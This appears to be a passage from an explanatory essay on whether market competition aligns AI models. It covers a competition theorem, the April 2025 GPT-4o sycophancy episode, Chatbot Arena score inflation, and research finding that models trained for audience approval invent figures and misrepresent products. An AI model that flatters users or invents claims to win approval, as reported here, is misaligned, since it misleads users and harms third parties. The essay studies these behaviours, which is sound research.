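In the simplest case, the user consults all the models before she decides. If a perfectly aligned model could have taught her the best action, given everything that she and the models know, in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model.

They also consider a user who calculates less. In each round of conversation she honestly reports how good she thinks each action is, and at the end she usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. She still ends up close to the best possible outcome if her information and the models' overlap enough that hers adds less once she has learned theirs. This guarantee is a proof of principle, because its limit on how far she may misjudge an action's value shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer.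 With only two actions to choose from, getting this limit down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations may go much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The remaining result is the most relevant to selection. The user tries out all the models, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one, as a hospital might after a trial period. In every equilibrium of this *best-AI selection game*, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. This holds whatever she and the models know.

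### Two drug makers

Suppose that drugs A and B are equally likely to be the better drug for a patient. The models can identify the better drug, but the doctor can't. She gets 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Provider A gets the same as the doctor, plus 0.6 if she prescribes drug A and minus 0.6 if she prescribes drug B. For provider B, the bonus and the penalty are reversed. The average of the two providers' payoffs always equals the doctor's payoff, so ε is zero.

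If provider A has no rival, it gets 1 on average from honest advice, because the doctor is always right and the bonuses and penalties cancel out. With a model that always recommends drug A, it gets 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1, because the advice is right half the time and the provider always earns the bonus, so it releases that model. The doctor may as well follow the advice, since she could do no better by guessing, and she gets 0.5 on average.

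Then provider B enters the market. The table shows the average payoffs for three kinds of advice that the doctor might follow.

| Advice | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Drug A when it is better, and half the time when it isn't | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Always the better drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the doctor follows advice that always favours drug A, provider B gets −0.1. It can do much better by releasing a model that leans towards drug B but is slightly more honest than provider A's. If this model recommends drug B whenever drug B is better and nine times in ten when it isn't, the doctor gets 0.55 and switches to it. Provider B now gets 1.09. Provider A gets almost nothing, so it has a reason to release an even more honest model. Each provider can gain by being more honest than the other until both models always recommend the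 better drug and the doctor gets 1.

Both providers have to end up honest, even though the doctor uses only one of the models. If the model she ignored were still biased, the provider she relied on could bias its advice slightly without losing her as a user.

### Why the theorem holds

In every row of the table, the doctor's payoff is the average of the two providers' payoffs. When she gets less than 1, at least one provider must too, and that provider would gain by releasing an honest model. The general proof of the selection theorem uses the same argument, with an allowance for ε.

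Suppose the user does more than 2ε worse than the aligned benchmark in some equilibrium. If any provider switched to the ideal model, the one a perfectly aligned provider would release, the user would choose it because it would serve her better than what she has. The outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.

Such a switch must raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. Apart from the constant, this average stays within ε of the user's payoff. It can overstate her present payoff by at most ε and understate her payoff from the ideal model by at most ε, but the gap between those two payoffs is larger than 2ε, so the average still rises. At least one provider's payoff must then rise too. That provider would gain by switching to the ideal model, so the situation was not an equilibrium.

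The proof also shows why the weights can't be negative. If a provider wanted patients to get worse, its payoff would be the exact opposite of the doctor's, and a negative weight would turn its payoff into hers. But then the average could rise because that provider's payoff fell, which would give the provider no reason to switch models.

### A bias that every provider shares

The result changes if both providers favour drug A. Each gets 1.1 when the doctor always prescribes drug A and 1 when she always prescribes the better drug. If both models always recommend drug A, neither provider gains by making its model more honest, and the doctor's payoff stays at 0.5. No weighted average can cancel the bias, because both payoffs favour drug A. When the weights add up to 1, ε is 0.6, and the theorem guarantees the doctor only 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is worse than she could do by tossing a coin.

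It is also an equilibrium for both models to be honest, because neither provider could mislead the doctor alone when she could use the other model. But a provider that switched to always recommending drug A would lose nothing, and would gain if its rival did the same. The providers therefore have little incentive to stay honest, and both can stop without making a deal. One provider that favours drug B would be enough to restore the guarantee.

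In real markets, customers pay the provider they choose, which could also remove a shared bias. Suppose the doctor pays a fee worth 0.2 to whichever provider she uses. Both models always recommend drug A, and the provider she doesn't use gets 1.1 from her prescriptions. If that provider switches to honest advice, she moves to its model, and the provider gets 1 plus the fee, or 1.2. So competition for customers can remove even a bias that all the providers share, as long as customers can tell which advice is better. Shared biases are therefore most likely to last when users don't notice them.

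Competing providers may share a bias towards AI itself, since every AI company gains when people study, buy or invest in AI. Language models repeatedly put AI options first when users ask for recommendations in several fields, according to *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). AI may sometimes be the right answer, and the bias may come from the training text rather than from commercial plans. Either way, a user who asks a rival model for a second opinion may well get the same advice.

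Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that two models both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern persists, competition to build better models will make their errors more alike.

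The same pattern is stronger in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The pattern is weaker for opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models lean in the same direction across topics, but models from different providers agree less than models from the same family.

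These studies measure mistakes and opinions, whereas the theorem concerns what providers want. The studies are more directly relevant to a second argument that Collina and colleagues give for the market alignment condition. If every developer tries to build an aligned model and misses in a random direction, the average of many such models would come close to the target even if each one were far off. Under their formula for this case, with two actions and two possible states of the world, it takes 254 independent models to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.1. This estimate is conservative and fewer models might be enough, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

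The models' errors also have to be independent. If the errors of many equally good models all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their answers cannot reduce the typical error below √ρ times that of a single model. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, averaging enough models removes more than half of the error, but at 0.77 it removes at most 12 percent.

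### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of models can match a user better than any single model does. They used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The simulated user was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge each scenario as an everyday person with common sense. The simulated providers were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. The researchers searched for the non-negative weights on the providers' scores that best reproduced the user's scores, and checked the fit on scenarios they had held back. A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the "user" was the average rating by real people.

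With all 100 variants, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent below that of the best single variant on ETHICS, and 71 to 75 percent below it on MovieLens, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. Results were similar when the team replaced the rewordings with distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

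In the theorem, the user's loss depends on ε itself, so squaring the error overstates the improvement. In unsquared units, the typical error fell by about 31 percent on ETHICS and about half on MovieLens. The theorem also depends on the largest error for any action in any situation, which can stay large while the average error falls.

A simple average of the variants did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single variant. If the variants' errors had been random and independent, averaging 100 of them should have cancelled most of the error. The variants seem instead to have shared a bias, which is unsurprising because all 100 were versions of one instruction to one model. The fitted weights could correct for part of that bias, so the results are some evidence for the market alignment condition, but also some evidence against the idea that random errors will produce it.

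The researchers also compared the answers of nine language models with those in OpinionQA, a dataset of responses to Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as gender, race and climate. Treating each respondent as a user, they found that the best non-negative combination of models matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and that the match generally improved as they added models. This is better evidence, because the people are real and the models weren't all variations on one instruction. But the models' survey answers are only a proxy for what their providers want, and a company's commercial aims may not affect its model's answers about climate policy.

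Finally, the team simulated the selection game with small tables of payoffs and up to six providers. Each provider began with the advice it would give as a monopolist. The providers then took turns making any change that would win over the user and leave the provider making it better off. As the proof requires, the user always got at least the minimum the theorem guarantees. In some cases she got exactly that, and in most she got more. Adding a second provider usually helped her a good deal. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the market alignment condition failed.

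### What the game leaves out

The proof assumes that every provider can release the user's ideal model. The theorem therefore applies to companies that are able to serve the user but prefer not to. If nobody knows how to build a model that gives honest advice on some subject, no provider can attract the user by offering one.

The theory also assumes that providers stick to the models they release. Collina and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because training is expensive and a released model has fixed weights. But a company can change a model's instructions overnight, and it could give a hospital excellent advice during a trial period and slightly worse advice after the hospital has signed. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption will fit less well as AI systems carry more memory from one conversation to the next, and that the theory would then need to use a different kind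 of game, one without commitment.

The user must also know how well each model would serve her across all the cases she might face. A doctor could perhaps estimate this from patients' recoveries, but few people could estimate it for career advice. In the terms of Price's equation, the game assumes a positive covariance between a model's benefit to the user and its growth, because the user always moves to whichever model does her the most good. If users misjudge the models, the covariance can become negative. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win over an audience made them more misaligned in nine out of ten cases.

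The theorem doesn't show that real companies will reach an equilibrium, which can be hard to find even in simpler games. Whether they respond to one another also matters, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. A judge hears a prosecutor, who always prefers a conviction, and a defence lawyer, who always prefers an acquittal. The lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, and the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to make the judge acquit as often as possible. The judge then reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time, no more often than if she had heard no one and always convicted. Asking several biased models for advice may therefore do little for a user unless their providers are competing to influence her.

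In these equilibria each provider acts alone, so they don't cover collusion. They also leave out the interests of everyone but the user. In the earlier example of sales-message models, a user who cares only about sales will want the model whose messages sell the most, however much they bother strangers, and competition will push providers towards that model. Likewise, a doctor's ideal model is good for patients only because she wants them to recover.

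### Many users and one model

The theorem assumes a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. How well competition serves these users depends on whether a provider can offer each of them a different model. A chatbot that remembers its users can adapt to each one, but a model that anyone can download behaves the same way with everyone who gives it the same input.

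The follow-up uses a weaker version of the market alignment condition. Each provider's payoff must be close to a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff must be close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. If this holds and providers can personalise their models, then in every equilibrium each user gets almost what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what the providers know in common. If a user were doing much worse than this, some provider could gain by offering her a better model without changing anything for anyone else.

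Without personalisation, the same condition can leave everybody badly off. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, need to know which of twenty crops will do well this year, and the answer is the same for both. Each farmer gets 1 for planting the right crop, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for planting nothing. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if Ann plants the right crop and 0.75 if Ben plants nothing. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the farmers swapped. Both providers know the answer.

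If each provider releases a single public model that tells the farmers nothing useful, Ann and Ben plant nothing and get 0.1 each, because a random guess is worth only 0.05. Each provider gets 0.75. A provider that published the answer would gain 0.25 from one farmer and lose 0.75 from the other, so neither publishes it. With personalised models, provider 1 can tell Ann the answer without telling Ben, and provider 2 can tell Ben. Both farmers then get 1, and the providers get 0.25 each. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic finding in economics that competing firms able to charge each customer a different price can end up driving prices down to cost.

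The outcome in this example is possible but not inevitable, because if both public models already gave the answer, neither provider could hide it alone. The follow-up also proves that public models serve every user well under a stronger condition, in which each provider's payoff is close to a non-negative combination of the users' own payoffs, provided that the models can tell users everything the providers know. But new users can weaken this guarantee. In another of the follow-up's examples, a provider gives its only user perfect advice, worth 1 to her, until a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep ignorant. The provider then gives neither user useful advice, and the first user's payoff falls to two thirds. With personalised models, newcomers do not weaken the guarantee for existing users.

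Personalisation helps only if rivals can reach the same user. A provider without rivals could use what it knows about each user to mislead her more effectively. The theorem also assumes that she can switch providers freely, but the memory that lets a chatbot tailor its answers to her may discourage her from leaving, because she would have to explain herself again to a competitor.

The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, this time with demographic groups as the users. Combinations of more models came closer to each group's opinions. The stronger condition was harder to meet, with errors roughly 30 to 40 percent larger. Its guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that becomes very large if even one group gets little weight from every provider. With a single model, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding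 one or two models cut it by orders of magnitude.

Among political groups, the models matched people who call themselves very conservative least well. The hardest groups to match in each comparison had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average. A larger error means a weaker guarantee, so the same competition can protect some users less than others, even if all of them judge the models perfectly.

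## What happens when buyers reward pleasing or persuasive output

Collina and colleagues assume that a user knows how well each model would serve her. In practice, someone who asks a chatbot for advice mostly knows how she felt about the answer when she read it. If users reward the answers they liked and developers use those rewards to shape later models, those models will give more answers of that kind, including flattering ones.

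OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval affects ChatGPT. After training a model on text and on examples of good answers, OpenAI uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When a new version looks promising, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Approval can therefore shape a model in training and influence whether OpenAI releases it and, later, whether customers stay.

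### People like hearing that they are right

Sycophancy would be easier to get rid of if people disliked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49 percent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

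The human answers came from top-voted Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists, who may well be blunter than a friend. Still, the models sided with the writer in half of the cases that the forum had decided the other way, which is a lot.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterwards, people who had talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the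 relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants read a dilemma and a reply, and imagined that the dilemma was their own. The effects were larger, at up to two points on the same scale. They did not depend noticeably on whether the reply was warm or neutral, or on whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a person. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

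In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, both in the live chats and in the first experiment with written dilemmas. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of why people became less willing to apologise. If ratings like these drive growth, the covariance in Price's equation is negative for this kind of advice.

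These results call for some caution. Each participant used only one kind of model, so nobody chose a flattering model over a frank one. The live chats dealt with fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, so some participants may have been right, and the frank model may have talked them into apologising needlessly. The written dilemmas avoid this problem because other people had already judged that the user was in the wrong. Finally, participants gave their ratings straight after a single exchange. A user who lost a friend might later think less of the chatbot that had encouraged her, if she connected the loss with its advice.

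### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a case in which users' approval led it to release a worse model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, somebody posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

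In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own overreliance on short-term feedback. In its second, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

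Giving more weight to users' ratings can make training favour flattery, even if nobody at the company wants that. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not call it sycophantic. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though its guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the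 update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether the model pleased users, which training had already rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than whether the model pleased users.

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring how people used the update and their feedback on it. Late on Sunday it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then the behaviour was a big story. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about it, and he found it notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all (Willison, 2025). The company promised to test for sycophancy before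 future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests look good.

OpenAI acted quickly, but it was correcting an extreme case. The experimental chatbot that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise was only about as approving as ordinary commercial systems, and that level of sycophancy did not cause a scandal.

### Choosing a model by public vote

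Many buyers have no time to compare models themselves, so they look at a ranking. One of the most influential has been Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57 percent of their contests.

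Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million contests between AI models on the Arena leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Over three months leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a rival developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting those models prompted the study.

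Publishing the best of several scores raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which questions and voters a model happens to get. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been identical, with margins that size, luck alone would have put the highest score about 20 points above the true level.

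In practice the versions differ, and the company can pick the one that voters like most. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, both of which did well in the company's own tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Based on simulations, Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, and in another that testing 10 raises it by about 100, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

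A company can also train a model on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. The researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of the leaderboard. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9 percent when it contained 70 percent Arena data. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The researchers estimate that four of the largest companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) get 62.8 percent of Arena's data.

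When a developer keeps the version that won on Arena and builds on it, the next model can inherit the traits voters liked, though not any luck in the score. Some of those traits, such as clear explanations, are surely good. But a visitor to Arena reads two answers and votes within minutes, without acting on either, so a buyer who follows the ranking will miss whatever problems the voters missed. The buyer may also get a different model from the one they voted for, since Arena did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

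### Models trained to win customers, votes and likes

People who use ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena give approval to answers to their own requests, but a company that buys AI to write advertisements wants approval from the people who see them. *Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, examines what happens when developers train models to win that audience's approval.

The experiment has three tasks. In the first, a model reads an Amazon description of an electronic product and writes a sales pitch. In the second, it reads the biography of a US congressional candidate and writes a short campaign speech. In the third, it reads a news article and writes a social media post about it. In every task, the model is instructed to stay faithful to the source.

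Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who hates being typecast. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like.

El and Zou trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these choices. One method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, *text feedback*, also trains it to predict what audience members thought of each message. The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for faults.

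The table gives the results for deception and disinformation. A model that was no more persuasive after training would win 50 percent of the audience's choices. In cells with two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Choices won after training | Fault | Messages with the fault before | Messages with the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
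| Sales | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

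El and Zou also found that populist language became more common in the campaign speeches, rising from 26.7 percent of speeches to about 30 percent for Qwen, and from 23.0 percent to between 24 and 25 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour also became slightly more common, but stayed below 2 percent.

The abstract presents these results as percentage increases, which makes some of them look larger than they are. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

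The evidence from the sales task is weak. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation by 57 percent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and the model's sales hardly increased. Llama did sell more, but its misleading pitches went from about 23 to at most 27.

On social media, competing for approval led Qwen to invent figures more often and Llama to do so less often. Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, and it gained more likes than any other model in the study. Llama also gained likes. It had started with nearly five times as many posts with invented figures as Qwen, and under text feedback both models ended up at around 5 percent. Perhaps this audience likes a certain number of statistics in a post and doesn't care where they come from, though two models are too few to tell.

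### What a simulated audience can tell us

Simulated audiences make it cheap to collect thousands of choices and train on them. The experiment shows that a model can become less honest when training rewards it only for being chosen, even when it is instructed to stick to the facts. To check whether the sales gains carried over to people, El and Zou asked volunteers which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The volunteers chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), which is close to the result with simulated customers.

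That is decent evidence that the trained model became more persuasive to people. It doesn't show that people were rewarding the false claims, because most of the pitches contained none. Also, nobody received a product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, which the original description never mentions. A real customer might find out when the case arrived, then return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou accept that real users could punish invented claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

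The results also depended on the choice of characters. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average. But disinformation in the campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

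El and Zou agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of the 100 messages they labelled by hand, so its checks were fairly reliable for what they measured. But the definitions were narrow. "Disinformation" meant any number not in the source, so the check flagged a death toll of 80 instead of 78 but missed lies that contained no numbers. The check for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which some real candidates use sincerely.

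El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help separate the two effects.

### Why rivals may not expose a hidden cost

If one company's assistant exploits its users, an honest competitor can tell them so to try to win their business, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows that informing customers may not be enough. In the example of the two drug makers, by contrast, a small fee was enough to remove a bias that both providers shared, as long as customers could tell which advice was better.

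In their example, a room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for everything and warns Hilton's guests about the extras. But a guest who listens to the warning can still book the $80 room, bring her own phone and take a taxi. If she would pay $10 to avoid that trouble, Hilton costs her the equivalent of $90, so she stays there. Transparent pays for the warnings but doesn't win the guests, who use them to get a better deal from Hilton.

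Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*. Educating customers makes them less profitable to Hilton without bringing them to Transparent, so neither company has a reason to do it. This remains true even if advertising is free and there are many competitors.

The result depends on how many customers are naive. If a share *m* of guests are naive, and only they buy the extras, competition lowers the room price to 100 − 20*m* dollars. For an informed guest, that price plus $10 of trouble is less than Transparent's $100 only if *m* is more than one half. With fewer naive guests, informed ones would prefer Transparent. If everyone were fully rational, hiding a price would backfire, because customers would assume it was high.

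Real customers often don't think that far ahead. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Over a printer's life, the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer.

An AI company could be in Hilton's position if it offered a cheap assistant and made its money from users who followed the assistant's shopping suggestions without comparing prices. A rival could charge more for an assistant without this bias and explain the difference. But informed users might keep the cheap assistant and ignore its suggestions, in which case the naive users would be subsidizing them, as in the hotel example.

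The model fits flattery less well. An informed user can easily ask a chatbot to be critical, but she may not notice when it is still agreeing with her too readily. If she can't protect herself, she has a reason to leave, and a franker rival has a reason to warn her. If the rival doesn't, the reason may be simpler than the curse of debiasing. People rate flattering answers more highly, and telling them that an assistant is too agreeable might not make them enjoy a less agreeable one any more.

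### When customers do correct the market

Markets have a better record than these cases suggest. *A market is a neural network* compares the way money flows back through an economy to the way training adjusts a neural network. It warns that markets will eventually discover whatever people find hardest to stop wanting, but grants that so far they have mostly met needs such as food, clothing and shelter, and have made people much better off.

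The GPT-4o episode partly supports the optimists. Users complained loudly, and within days OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well in its own tests. Neither of the company's accounts of the episode mentions customers leaving, so the threat to its reputation may have mattered more than lost sales. A company that hopes to keep subscribers for years also has reason to look beyond their first reactions. After the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

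Professional buyers can judge AI systems better than ordinary users can because they can measure results. A company that uses AI to process invoices can count the mistakes, and a software team can see whether the code runs. Flattering output won't make up for failing those checks. Such a buyer can also run its own trial instead of trusting a public ranking, and the trial costs little compared with a large contract. The trial may also help other customers, if the supplier fixes the faults for everyone or the buyer tells others about them.

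Correction works best when harm is visible, comes soon and falls on the person who chose the product. The praise ChatGPT gave in April 2025 met all three conditions, because it was absurd enough to post online, users saw it at once, and it spoiled their own conversations. A watch case made of the wrong material comes close to meeting them. Voters may not discover an invented statistic in a campaign speech until after the election, if at all, and the result also affects people who voted for the other candidate.

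Advice about a quarrel with a friend often meets none of these conditions. The user can't see what a franker adviser would have said, and the friendship may take months to fade. Some of the harm also falls on the friend, who never saw the conversation and has no say in which chatbot the user keeps using.

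## What happens when buyers cannot see what they are selecting

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can at least read the advice, but buyers often know less about what they are getting. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this can close a market down. In its example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a *lemon*, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so all the cars sell at one price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value their cars at their quality, and buyers value them at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars stop selling and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car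 is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof's used-car market fails because sellers know more than buyers. He notes that the two sides could trade if they had the same estimate of each car's quality. But if a product, unlike a car, makes copies of itself, a hidden fault can spread even when buyers and sellers know equally little about it.

### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which software decides what machines produce. Each firm runs one machine, buys electricity for it and sells the output. The output consists of new machines and *consumption goods*, which stand for everything people want. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. It loads its own software onto every copy, so the copies have the same *h*. Each machine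 lasts one round of production, so machines with *h* = 1 exactly replace themselves.

Machines with a higher *h* appear through small errors in copying the software. The machines work for firms, and people own both the firms and the electricity. The machines don't want to spread, and they don't compete with people for jobs or power as the AI systems in Hendrycks's scenario do.

Ely and Szentes give no numerical example, so the following one is not theirs. Suppose *M* machines share 100 units of electricity equally and produce 400*M* ÷ (*M* + 100) units of output.

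| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. More machines would produce more in total, but each would get less electricity, and the extra output wouldn't cover the cost of replacing the added machines. At 300 machines, the economy is as large as it can get and people receive nothing.

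In an ordinary economy, prices would keep the number near 100. Economists call a set of prices a *competitive equilibrium* if supply matches demand and no firm can earn more by doing something else. According to the *first welfare theorem*, such an equilibrium is efficient under standard conditions, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Ely and Szentes ask whether such an equilibrium is still efficient when machines copy themselves, and whether it is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a few new variants cannot spread. The answer depends on what buyers can see.

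### Machines that buyers can read

Suppose first that buyers can tell exactly what type each machine is. In the numerical example, an ordinary machine uses one unit of electricity to make one copy of itself and one unit of goods. Electricity and goods each cost 1 per unit, so the goods pay for the electricity, the copy pays for the next machine, and the firm breaks even.

Now a machine appears that makes 1.5 copies and only 0.5 units of goods. Buyers recognise its copies, and their market price is zero. A firm that ran the machine would earn 0.5 from the goods and pay 1 for the electricity. No other amount of electricity makes the machine profitable, so the firm leaves it switched off and the type dies out. This example illustrates the first of Ely and Szentes's three theorems, that an efficient and evolutionarily stable equilibrium exists when machines are transparent.

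Transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome, because buyers must also pay less for self-promoting machines once they recognise them. If machines of every type sold for 1, a firm running the self-promoting machine would get 0.5 for the goods and 1.5 for the copies, which would cover its costs of 2. It would have no reason to switch the machine off, and the type would spread. These prices are also an efficient equilibrium as long as no such machine appears, but the equilibrium is not stable.

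### Machines that nobody can read

In the second case, nobody can tell the types apart, including the firms that own the machines. Every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity. A type whose machines put both of their units of output into copies would double in number each generation. At that rate, a type that began as one machine in a million would be as common as the ordinary type after 20 generations.

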